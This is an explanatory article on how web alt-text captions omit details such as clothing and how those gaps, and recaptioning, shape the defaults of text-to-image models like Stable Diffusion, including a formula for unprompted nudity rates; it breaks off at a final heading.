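# Gaps in web image captions, and recaptioning as a way to control text-to-image models

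## How a text-to-image model learns from scraped captions

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. It learns to do this from a training set of images, each paired with a text called a caption, which a person or a program may have written. For years developers took most of their captions from web pages, using alt text, the short text that many images carry for readers who cannot see them. Alt text was free and there were billions of examples, but it leaves out much of what the images show, including what the people in them are wearing.

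These omissions matter because prompts also leave things out. The prompt "a woman on a beach" doesn't mention clothing, so what the model draws depends on the images it trained on and the text paired with them. Developers can replace or supplement scraped captions with longer ones written by another model, which is called recaptioning. Whether this gives better control over unrequested content, especially nudity, depends on what captions do during training and why scraped captions omit so much.

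### What alt text is for

Every image on a web page sits in an HTML tag with an "alt" attribute, which the page's author can fill with text. Screen readers speak this text aloud or send it to a braille display, and search engines use it to index the image. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets technical standards for the web and publishes guidance on writing alt text. Its basic rule, explained in *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, is that an image needs a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose".

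Alt text depends on the page's purpose, so one picture can need different texts on different sites. W3C gives the example of an image of the world with two alt texts, neither of which mentions a planet. The text is "International Travel" on a travel site, where the image links to the international section, and "International Campuses" on a university site.

W3C's *Images Tutorial* explains how to write alt text for common cases. The text for a printer icon should name the printing function rather than describe the icon. A purely decorative image should have an empty alt attribute. For an ordinary photograph, the page's author has to judge what matters in context. A bird's exact appearance may deserve only a brief mention on a website about parks but more detail on a website about birds.

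The example furthest from description is a stock photograph of a happy family, in W3C's *Informative Images*. A company has put it on its site to seem welcoming, and the recommended alt text is "We're family-friendly". This deliberately leaves out how many people are in the picture, how old they are and what they are wearing. The draft version of *Informative Images* says the right text "typically isn't a literal description of the image". It also says that if the photograph only improved the look of the page, the page's author could treat it as decoration and leave the text empty.

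When a fuller description of an image exists, it is often outside the alt attribute. For a photograph of two leaders shaking hands in a news story, W3C's suggested alt text only names them. If the same photograph appears on a site about the finer points of diplomacy, W3C proposes a second text describing the room, the facial expressions and the other people present, and suggests putting it elsewhere on the page or in a separate file. A scraper that collects only alt attributes will miss this second text.

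This advice is reasonable, since a blind reader following a summit does not want a description of every necktie. But a model being trained to draw summits could learn from that detail.

### Building LAION-5B

LAION-5B was the largest public collection of such captions when the non-profit research organisation LAION released it in March 2022. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of around three billion web pages roughly every month. They extracted image tags with alt text from the archive's metadata, ran language detection on the texts and downloaded the images. They then discarded texts under five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and files that were redundant, too large or possibly malicious.

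Most of the discarded pairs failed the last filter, which used OpenAI's CLIP model. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs so that the vectors for an image and its own text point in similar directions, while those for mismatched pairs do not. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Schuhmann and colleagues removed English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26.

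Filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in other languages, and 1.27 billion have text whose language the software could not identify, often the names of products or places. According to the *LAION-5B* datasheet, LAION distributes the images' web addresses and alt text, and anyone training on the dataset has to download the images.

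A caption passes the CLIP filter if it is sufficiently *about* the image, even if it is incomplete. Schuhmann and colleagues print a few search results from the finished dataset that happen to illustrate this. The top result for "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset" was a picture captioned "sun snow dog", and a search for "An armchair that looks like an apple" returned one captioned "Green Apple Chair". In both cases the researchers' query describes the scene better than the caption does. These examples are hand-picked, but other researchers have since counted what LAION's captions omit.

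Many images on the web have no alt text. The pipeline excludes them, along with decorative images whose authors correctly left the attribute empty. The model never trains on these images, so the gaps that matter are in the captions that remain. For example, a caption may mention a dog but not its colour, or name a dress's designer without describing the dress.

Sexual images remained in the dataset. An automatic classifier flagged 3% of the images, roughly 175 million, as "NSFW" (not safe for work). Schuhmann and colleagues tagged potentially offensive material so that each user could decide whether to exclude it, and they advised against using the unmodified dataset in deployed products. LAION (2024) has since released Re-LAION-5B, a revised version without the known links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

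### One training step

Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, learned from this material. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* lists the English part of LAION-5B and subsets of it as the training data for the first version. The model follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, had introduced shortly before. It is a diffusion model, meaning that it learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. A single step of training goes like this:

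1. Take an image and its caption. A separate network compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. In Stable Diffusion a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, with four numbers at each point.
2. Pick a noise level at random and add that much random noise to the latent. At the lowest levels the picture is barely grainy. At the highest almost nothing of it is left.
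3. Run the caption through the text encoder, which turns it into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word).
4. Give the main network the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption's vectors. It outputs an estimate of the noise.
5. Compare the estimate with the noise from step 2, and adjust the network's weights to make the squared difference smaller.

To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and has the network estimate the noise in it. It removes some of that noise, repeats the process for dozens of rounds or more, and then expands the cleaned latent into pixels.

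This procedure doesn't check whether the caption is accurate or complete. The network learns to use the caption only as far as it helps predict the noise. When noise has nearly wiped out the picture, the words "red dress" strongly indicate what was there. A caption like "summer collection" helps much less, because the network can only rely on whatever usually appears with those words.

Everything the model gets from a prompt passes through the text encoder. Rombach and colleagues had trained theirs jointly with the rest of the system. Stable Diffusion instead uses the text half of a ready-made CLIP model and keeps it frozen, so its weights do not change while the image network learns. This CLIP model is a larger version of the one that chose the captions. The encoder's output reaches the image network through cross-attention, which calculates how relevant each token is to each location in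 the latent and draws information from the tokens accordingly. "Red" can therefore affect the region where the dress is without affecting the sky.

A frozen encoder also imposes limits. If it gives two phrases nearly the same vectors, the image network has little information to distinguish them. Encoders also limit the length of captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit as 77 tokens for the CLIP encoders in Stable Diffusion and 300 for the T5 encoder in a later model, PixArt-Σ. Alt text seldom comes near 77 tokens, but a paragraph of careful description can easily exceed that.

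### Dropped captions and guidance

For about one training sample in ten, developers replace the caption with empty text. This teaches the same network to estimate noise without a description, so that at generation time it can produce two estimates to compare, one made with the prompt and one without. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this method, which is called classifier-free guidance.

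*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* tested dropping the condition 10%, 20% and 50% of the time in a model that used category labels instead of captions. The two lower rates worked about equally well, and 50% was consistently worse. Ten per cent became the usual rate, and CompVis reports using it in the last two of Stable Diffusion's four training stages. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses the same random dropping, in a new kind of diffusion model.

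At each step of generation the network runs twice, and the software combines the results:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy latent at the current step, c is the encoded prompt, and w is the guidance strength. ε(z, c) is the network's noise estimate with the prompt, ε(z) is its estimate with the empty text, and ε̃ is the estimate that the software goes on to use. When w is zero, ε̃ equals the estimate with the prompt. When w is larger, the software subtracts ε(z) from ε(z, c), multiplies the difference by w, and adds the result to ε(z, c). For example, if the estimate at some point in the grid is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, the difference is 0.2. At w = 6.5, ε̃ is 0.5 + 6.5 × 0.2 = 1.8, well above both of the network's estimates.

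That value of w is realistic. Many programs use a "guidance scale" equal to 1 + w, the convention in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), and CompVis's sample code for Stable Diffusion sets that scale to 7.5.

Guidance makes pictures match their prompts better but also makes them more alike. In Ho and Salimans' tests on small images, raising w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can recognise the pictures with confidence, from about 54 to 260. The FID, which measures how far the generated pictures as a group differ from real ones (lower is better), started at 1.8, improved slightly, then worsened to 26. Ho and Salimans asked whether this loss of variety is acceptable in deployed models, where some parts of the data are already scarce.

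Guidance also affects details that the prompt leaves out, because the difference between the two estimates includes whatever tended to accompany the prompt's words in training. If most pictures with "wedding cake" in the caption showed white, tiered cakes, then guidance towards "wedding cake" also pushes the image towards a white, tiered cake.

### Defaults

A prompt is underspecified with respect to any attribute it leaves open, and every prompt leaves most attributes open. For example, "a cookie in a bakery" does not mention the cookie's shape. A hundred images generated from that prompt will show some mixture of round, square and star-shaped cookies, and that mixture is the model's *default* for cookie shape. The mixture can be very lopsided. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) reports cookies that came out round 98% of the time. The paper uses "default behavior" only for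 cases where a single value appears in at least 80% of the images. In the wider sense used here, a model that drew round and square cookies equally often would also have a default.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, call the same phenomenon "attribute hallucination". For example, the prompt "a doctor" may consistently yield a man in a white coat, though it mentions neither sex nor clothing. The label seems a little harsh, because the model cannot draw a doctor without filling in details, such as clothing, that a sentence can leave out. The open question is which details it fills in, and *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) examines the internals of diffusion models to see how they determine such attributes, including the colour of clothing.

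Changing the captions in the training data, without altering the images, changes what a text-to-image model draws without being asked and what a user can tell it to draw or leave out. Captions can therefore be used for alignment, the effort to make a model do what its users and developers want.

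## What web captions leave out

A scraped caption can be a bad description in four ways. It can be unrelated to the image, describe it incorrectly, name only the subject, or describe the image fairly well but leave out one kind of attribute, such as clothing.

Some alt text on the web is obviously unrelated to its image. Betker, Goh and colleagues give three examples in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, their paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. A photograph of a white bathtub came with "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". A quilt with an iron on it had "is he finished...just about!", and a jar of rhubarb had "23 (19 of 30) 1200", from which a network can learn nothing about rhubarb. Cleaning doesn't remove all such text. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* that Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million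 web images with cleaned alt text, still contains "make a recipe that will please the whole family with this recipe!"

A wrong caption does more harm than an incomplete one because it ties a word to something the image doesn't show. If a caption puts a cat to the left of a dog when the cat is on the right, the model is trained on the wrong meaning of "left".

A caption can be accurate even if it names only the subject of the image. *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "A dog runs with a tennis ball in its mouth", which fits a dog of any colour on grass or on snow. According to Betker and colleagues, such captions tend to omit background objects like the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of things, their colours and sizes, and any writing visible in the picture.

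The omission of a single attribute is the hardest fault to notice. A caption can run to several sentences without mentioning what anyone is wearing, and a person checking it against the picture would probably find nothing wrong. LAION's CLIP filter, which removes text unrelated to the image, doesn't catch the omission either. The gap only appears when someone counts how many captions in a large set mention clothing.

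### Why people omit the obvious

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described maxims that people follow in conversation, mostly without thinking. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. The maxim of relevance is to stay on topic. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used these maxims to predict what captions would leave out.

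Most people would caption a photograph of a cat and a dog "a cat and a dog". If the cat is on the left, "a cat left of a dog" is also true, but it suggests that the position matters, and it doesn't make clear whose left is meant. Nobody would add that there are no parrots. For six cats, people would usually write "a group of cats", because counting takes effort and few readers want the number. People choose different details when they have a particular question to answer, which linguists call the question under discussion. For example, someone who knows that the cat is newly adopted will write about the cat.

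The result is reporting bias, the systematic difference between what is there and what people mention. In ordinary text, "people murder" is more likely to appear than "people breathe". As Wu and colleagues note, this rarely causes people trouble because they fill in the missing facts from what they already know. A model starts training without that knowledge.

If caption writers follow the maxims, clothing words should be common on shopping pages and scarce beside news and holiday photographs. Most people in photographs are dressed, so a writer following the maxim of quantity will not say so. But a shop selling a dress will name it, because the dress is the subject of the page.

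### Counting the omissions

Kamath and colleagues tested their predictions by searching several collections of image texts for keywords that express four kinds of information. They searched for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" to find text about where things are, and for the numbers from two to ten, as words and as digits, to find text about how many there are. They used "not" and "n't" for what is absent, and "before" and "after" for what comes before or after the moment shown.

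Keyword searches produce false hits, so the researchers compared a sample of 100 hits for each category in each collection with the images. In LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, about 0.3% of captions (roughly 7 million of 2.3 billion) contain one of the four spatial phrases, but some of these, like "jeans under $25", don't describe position. The published rates imply that about a third of the sampled hits were genuine, which lowers the rate to 0.1%, or a little over 2 million captions. With a sample of only 100, the genuine share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 43%, which puts the corrected rate between about 0.07% and 0.13%.

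The table gives the keyword rate and then the corrected rate, as percentages of the texts in each collection. COCO is a set of photographs with captions written by paid online workers. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are models that answer questions about images, and their columns cover the mixed datasets they were trained on.

| Kind of information | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
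| Spatial | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Temporal | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

For comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.

The correction is largest for text from the web. Almost every number in a COCO caption counts something in the picture, but only about one in five does in LAION, presumably because web text is full of prices, sizes and dates. The correction also removes half the counting hits in the LLaVA-1.5 data. GPT-4 wrote much of that data, and many of the false hits were errors, such as a wrong count or a "left of" that should have been "right of". Captions written by models also leave things out.

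These rates probably underestimate how often captions use spatial or negative language, because the keyword lists are short. Reading the matched captions removes false hits but cannot recover captions that the keywords missed. The spatial list omits "behind" and "next to", and Kamath and colleagues deliberately left out "on" because on the web it mostly appears in phrases like "on sale". In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched for a longer list of negations that included "no" and "without", and found them in 0.54% of COCO captions, more than double the 0.2% in the table. Even if LAION's rate were triple the 0.1% reported, negation would still be far rarer than the word "black".

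### Whether more data helps

Even if only 0.1% of captions mention position, a large enough dataset contains millions of examples that a model might learn from. Kamath and colleagues tested this with 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The versions differed in model size, training length and the number of image-caption pairs available from LAION (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion). Each version had to pick the right caption for an image from several options.

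Model size made little difference. On the spatial test, where guessing scores 25%, one of the smallest models scored 30.6% and the largest 28.4%. On "before" and "after", where guessing scores 50%, the models scored between 52% and 59%. Counting did improve with scale, but the fitted trend implied that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. On negation, every model scored 11% to 13%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models ignored the word "not" and chose the caption whose other words best fitted the picture. Since the first Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, this is one reason to expect trouble with "no" in prompts.

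The researchers also tested a model whose training data included captions translated from other languages. It did worse on three of the four tests and slightly better on negation. They take this as evidence that speakers of every language omit the same things. This evidence is rather weak. It comes from one model, and the largest drop was in counting, where the test images came from LAION's English captions and so may have favoured the model trained only on those captions.

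The scaling experiment establishes only that more captions of the same kind don't close the gap, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title. Different training data can close it. Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model with undisclosed training data, scored 98.3% on the spatial test.

### Whether instructions help

To rule out the possibility that the omissions persist because some things are hard to put into words, Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions: those used for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (a caption collection made for Molmo), and a new set that asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind.

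| Kind of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions mention counts and positions, and people supplied both. People said little about negation or time until asked. COCO's instructions had instead told workers not to describe the past or future.

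When the researchers kept COCO's instructions but raised the minimum length from 8 words to 50, the share of captions with spatial and counting information roughly doubled, but 50 captions still contained no negations or temporal statements. People mostly wrote more of what they were already inclined to say. Anyone who wants dense captions to mention clothing may therefore need to ask for it explicitly rather than rely on length.

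The effect on models is less certain. Collecting a full training set under the new instructions was too expensive, so the researchers approximated one using an existing set of counting questions. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose slightly, from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data.

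### Colour words in LAION

Colours are much commoner in captions than negations, but the colours people mention are a skewed sample. Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Is BERT Blind?*, searched 2.33 billion English LAION captions for colour words that came directly before a noun. For a colour *c* and a noun *w* they computed

P(c | w) = n(c, w) / n(w)

where n(c, w) is the number of times the colour immediately precedes the noun and n(w) is the number of times the noun occurs. They then took the likeliest of nine colours for each noun and compared it with the object's usual colour.

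People mention a banana's colour when it is not yellow, so the most likely colour word for bananas was green. For swans it was black, and for wood it was white. Among nouns for things with a typical colour, the most likely colour word was correct for 55% of those on a general list and 71% of those on a list of fruits and vegetables.

Some of the mismatches may have another cause. For example, "black" was the top colour for cherries, perhaps because black cherry is a variety and a flavour. The method also doesn't give a mention rate, since nobody checked what colour the bananas in the images were. OpenCLIP, trained on these same captions, picked the right colour for 94% of the general list and 80% of the fruits and vegetables. It would have done worse if it had learned from the captions alone, so it must have learned its default colour for bananas, yellow, from the images, even though the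 captions seldom mention it.

### Hateful text beside ordinary images

Captions can also add things that the images don't show. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues audited the alt text in LAION-2B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the two datasets' 160 files, 16 million in all. The language classifier pysentimiento gave each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeting a particular person or group, and being aggressive. In LAION-400M, 0.298% of captions scored above 0.5 on at least one of these, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B.

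They then compared the text scores with LAION's own "not safe for work" score, which depends only on the image. Pysentimiento rated 6.25% of captions as hateful among images that LAION's classifier flagged, and 0.24% among images that passed. Filtering by image therefore removes the group with the highest rate of hateful captions. But so few images are flagged that, by these figures, roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions belong to images that pass. Birhane and colleagues found inoffensive pictures whose alt text described sexual violence against women.

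The rates depend on the classifier's judgement, with no correction of the kind Kamath and colleagues made. The classifier scored a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants as 90% likely to be hateful, though some readers would call it hostile but not hateful. The exact percentages matter less here than the mismatch between text and image. A filter that removes every nude picture can still leave pictures of clothed women with sexual or violent captions.

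### What is known about clothing

No published audit of LAION appears to measure how often its captions mention clothing or nudity, either overall or separately for women and men. The closest counts come from smaller datasets.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues studied negations in Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five descriptions each by paid workers. Of 896 sentences with a negation, 282 (32%) said that someone had no shirt on and 59 (7%) that someone had no shoes. The researchers read this as a sign of the norm that people are supposed to be fully dressed. Writers mention a missing shirt, like a green banana, because it differs from what they expect.

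About one description in 570 across the whole collection uses a negation to report a missing shirt. The true number of mentions must be higher, because the search excluded words ending in "-less" and so missed "shirtless". That word was common enough to appear in a list of 83 adjectives for Flickr30K in *Phrase Localization and Visual Relationship Detection with Comprehensive Image-Language Cues* (2016). The list has no word for being dressed. The habit also appears in German. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports three pictures of shirtless people for which both English and German writers used a negation.

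These counts don't show how often writers mention that someone is shirtless, because nobody counted how many photographs in Flickr30K show a shirtless person. Writers might mention it nearly always or one time in ten, and we can't tell which. The counts also don't separate men from women.

Wang and colleagues did compare captions by gender, using COCO images, but the captions came from a captioning model. For objects that human annotators had marked in an image, they checked whether the generated caption mentioned the object, controlling for object size and position. Captions mentioned a visible dress less often when the largest person in the image was labelled male, and a visible tie less often when that person was labelled female. Some of the dresses belonged to people in the background. Of the 500 object types the researchers started with, 23 showed a difference at the 95% confidence level.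 If they could test all 500, about 25 would reach that level by chance, so the dress and tie results are little more than a reason to look further.

Conceptual Captions is a poor place to look for mentions of nudity, because its makers discarded images with pornographic alt text.

Much of the data needed to study what LAION's captions leave out about people now exists. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) located almost 200 million people in 107.5 million images and labelled their apparent gender. A captioning model then described each person, and the printed examples mention clothes, such as "a dark blazer over a white collared shirt". The paper also compares alt text by gender, but it looks at crime-related words and tone rather than clothes. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict.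 Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women.

### How to audit clothing mentions

An audit needs to know both what the image shows and what the caption states. The mention rate for a clothing state *a*, such as being bare-chested, among people of gender *g* is

m(a, g) = (images showing *a* on a person of gender *g* whose captions state *a*) / (all images showing *a* on a person of gender *g*)

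One way to measure it would be as follows.

1. Select LAION images with exactly one clearly visible person. Alt text describes the whole image, so in a group picture it is often impossible to tell whose clothes the caption means.
2. Have people label the clothing from the image alone, without seeing the caption. The categories should include ordinary dress, swimwear, underwear, a bare chest and full nudity. The descriptions from Girrbach and colleagues could help find the rarer categories, but they can't replace the labels, because a captioner may also leave clothing out.
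3. Search the alt text for garments, states of undress and parts of the body.
4. Read a sample of the hits to remove false ones. "Nude" is also a shade of lipstick.
5. Read a sample of the captions with no hits, to find mentions that the keywords missed.
6. Compare the rates for women and men within each category, and separately for different kinds of website.

Kamath and colleagues' correction lacks step 5, which can change the estimate considerably when mentions are rare. Suppose that 10,000 images show someone in a T-shirt and 300 of their captions contain a keyword. If 80 of 100 sampled hits are genuine, the estimate is 240 captions, or 2.4%. If a reader then checks 500 of the remaining 9,700 captions and finds 5 missed mentions, that 1% rate implies another 97 captions and raises the estimated mention rate to about 3.4%.

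The audit could be fairly small. If the mention rate were 5% for men and 8% for women, about 1,060 images of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the work would go into finding enough images in the rare categories.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) found that gender labels taken from the caption's own words were right for 92% of COCO images labelled as women and 95% of those labelled as men. But this method discards every caption that doesn't mention gender, and those may be the captions that don't mention clothing either. COCO's annotators also sometimes guessed a person's gender from context. The classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained sometimes relies on clothing when most of the person is hidden. An audit should leave such images out, because clothing would affect both the gender label and the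 result. For a trial run on COCO, *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) supplies labels for the apparent gender and skin colour of 28,315 people.

The split by website matters because what counts as obvious depends on the page. An adult's nudity would be worth mentioning in a family album, but it is the norm on a pornographic site, so by Grice's reasoning captions there would often omit it and give a name or an act instead. An auditor could test this because LAION distributes the web address of every image. If this is true, captions that don't mention clothing would usually accompany dressed people on some sites and naked people on others, and a model trained on both would be given the same omission in each case.

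## How an unmentioned attribute becomes the default

Captions that leave out clothing can cause two problems. A model may see a clothing word too rarely to learn it, and then it can't draw the garment when a user asks for it. Or it may learn the word but, when a prompt doesn't mention clothing, still draw what it learned from images whose captions didn't mention it either. Wu and colleagues describe both problems. A model may struggle to tell a black dog from a brown one if dogs of every colour share one caption, and a search for "a flag" may return mostly American flags.

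Teaching a model a word and changing its default require different remedies. More captions containing the word should help the model learn it, but they can shift the default in either direction, depending on which images get those captions.

### Knowing a word and having a default

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured separately which attributes image generators draw by default and which they can draw when prompted. Four generators were given prompts about 30 everyday objects that either left an attribute open ("a table in a living room") or named it ("a glass table"). A model that answers questions about images then scored which attributes appeared. When the prompt left the attribute open, the tables were mostly wooden and the aeroplanes were mostly passenger planes. The generators could draw a glass table or a military aeroplane when the prompt named one.

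Some words in the prompt did not control the image. Prompts for beds "without pillows" produced beds with pillows. Most of the generators also confused "open" and "closed" when the prompt used those words, although they drew both states when the prompt used neither. Since they could draw a closed refrigerator, the problem was the link between the word and the picture.

The generators did best with colours, materials and patterns. They probably handle clothing words well too, because these words name visible things, they combine easily with other words ("a woman in a red coat"), and online shops use them constantly. This is an inference, since Teotia and colleagues left people out of their benchmark. Rassin and colleagues still found some defaults in clothing, even though the models had very likely learned words such as "bow tie" and "trousers". When the prompt mentioned a tie without giving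 its type, Stable Diffusion 3 drew a necktie every time. A newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, consistently put "a princess at a children's party" in a dress and tiara.

Omission can still weaken learning. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-video models on clips of coloured letters moving across a black background. A program wrote the captions, so the researchers could delete or falsify any share of the details. With complete captions, the model gave letters the requested colour 95% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten colours. Accuracy fell to 39% when the training captions omitted each detail half the time, and to 21% when they gave every detail but half of the details were wrong.

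The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for clothing in a large image model. The researchers trained on 50,000 clips, whereas LAION has billions of captions. Their test prompts also named every detail, but hardly any of the incomplete training captions did, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar prompts. So the default is the bigger concern for common garments.

### Deriving the default

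The derivation starts from a distinction that Misra, Zitnick and colleagues drew in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015). They trained image classifiers on human-written tags and captions to estimate, for each word, both the probability that the thing was in the picture and the probability that a person would mention it if it was. The second probability can be low even for whole objects. In COCO, captions mentioned the most neglected object in only about half of the images that showed it.

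Misra and colleagues wanted to recover what was in the picture, but the same two quantities also predict what a generator will draw when the prompt leaves something out.

Take all the training images of one subject, such as people on a beach, and an attribute with possible values *a*, *b* and so on. Let p(a) be the share of these images that show *a*, and let m_a be the mention rate, the share of the images showing *a* whose captions state it. A *silent caption* is one that says nothing about the attribute. An image showing *a* has a silent caption with probability 1 − m_a. By Bayes' rule, the share of *a* among the images with silent captions is

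P(a | silent) = p(a)(1 − m_a) / Σ_b p(b)(1 − m_b)

where the sum runs over all the values of the attribute, including *a*. The numerator is the share of all the images that show *a* and have a silent caption. The denominator is the share of all the images that have a silent caption.

This share should be the model's default because the network learns to predict the noise added to training images, given their text. If it learned this perfectly and the software used no guidance, it would generate each kind of image for a text as often as that kind appeared with the text in training. A prompt that doesn't mention clothing should therefore produce the mix of clothing found in images whose captions don't mention it.

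The argument makes three assumptions:

- Captions are true. A false caption would remove an image from the silent group and also teach the model the wrong meaning of a word.
- Short prompts resemble silent captions. A caption can be silent about clothing and still be long, detailed and quite unlike anything a user types.
- The rest of the caption doesn't give the attribute away. "Swimming lesson" names no garment but almost guarantees swimwear, so the formula has to be applied to one kind of scene at a time.

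With only two values, it is easier to see what matters by writing the formula as odds:

P(a | silent) / P(b | silent) = [p(a) / p(b)] × [(1 − m_a) / (1 − m_b)]

The first factor comes from the images, and the second depends on how often captions omit each value. If captions state *a* 2% of the time and *b* 4% of the time, the second factor is 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, so the default is nearly the same as the mixture in the images. If they state *a* 95% of the time and *b* 99% of the time, the factor is 0.05/0.01, or 5. Differences in mention rates therefore have little effect when captions rarely mention an attribute, but can have a large effect when they usually do.

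### An invented example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of some subject, of which 100 show nudity and 900 show clothed people. The numbers are invented, and only the captions change in the table.

| Nude images whose captions say so | Clothed images whose captions say so | Silent captions, nude | Silent captions, clothed | Default share of nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 20 | 630 | 3% |
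| 10% | 60% | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 2% | 4% | 98 | 864 | 10% |
| 95% | 99% | 5 | 9 | 36% |

If captions mention nudity for 80% of nude pictures and clothing for 30% of clothed ones, few nude pictures remain among those whose captions mention neither. Grice's maxims predict roughly this pattern for holiday photographs. The rates could instead be 10% and 60% if most of the nude pictures came from adult sites and most of the clothed ones from shops. The default rate of nudity would then be nearly seven times as high, even though the images are identical.

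Adding clothing descriptions to the captions of clothed people, while leaving the captions of nude people unchanged, raises the default share of nudity, because it leaves fewer clothed people among the images whose captions mention neither clothing nor nudity. A captioner that describes coats and dresses in detail but avoids mentioning nudity would have this effect.

The 36% in the last row is a poor forecast of what a real model would do. Only 14 of the 1,000 captions omit the attribute, so the model has few such examples to learn from, and a short prompt may no longer resemble anything in training. The figure shows how sensitive the formula becomes when nearly every caption mentions the attribute.

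### Testing the formula

The letter videos cleanly test the case of equal mention rates. Zheng and colleagues removed every mention of one attribute from the captions and changed nothing else, so the mention rate was zero for all of that attribute's values. The formula predicts that the generated videos will have the same mixture as the training videos, in which every colour was equally common.

The prediction was roughly right. Over four training runs without guidance, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixtures, which is zero when they match, was 0.099 for colour and 0.029 for size. The colour figure is about what would result if one of the ten colours rose from 10% to 25% of the letters and the rest stayed equal to each other. The size figure is about what would result if one of the three sizes rose from 33% to about 45%. Each run favoured different values, with no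 consistent direction, so the formula can be right on average and still be wrong about any particular model. Zheng and colleagues fairly conclude that omitting an attribute makes it uncontrollable.

Direction of movement hardly drifted, with a divergence of 0.006. The captions still gave each letter's start and end positions, from which the model could infer the direction, so under the third assumption they didn't really omit it.

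For each of 50 combinations of an object and an attribute, Rassin and colleagues collected up to 150 LAION captions that named the object without stating or implying the attribute. They used these captions as prompts for three versions of Stable Diffusion and compared the generated images with the real images originally paired with the captions. The frequencies of the attribute's values in the two sets correlated at 0.73 to 0.88. On average, 10% to 13% of the generated images would have needed a different value for the frequencies to match.

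With newly written short prompts, the correlation fell to between 0.61 and 0.72, and the mismatch rose to 17% or 18%. The drop in correlation measures how far short prompts differ from captions that don't mention the attribute. It is noticeable, but most of the agreement remains.

This experiment doesn't show that images whose captions omit the attribute predict the default better than the whole dataset does, because Rassin and colleagues didn't compare the two. Teotia and colleagues got a correlation of 0.85 using training images selected without regard to their captions. That is consistent with the formula, because the two groups look much alike when captions rarely mention the attribute. One of their exceptions was flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but which the model seldom drew unless asked. The formula would explain this if captions usually mention that a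 bird is flying and rarely mention that it is perched, but Teotia and colleagues didn't check the captions for this.

### Engineers and mechanics in Stable Diffusion

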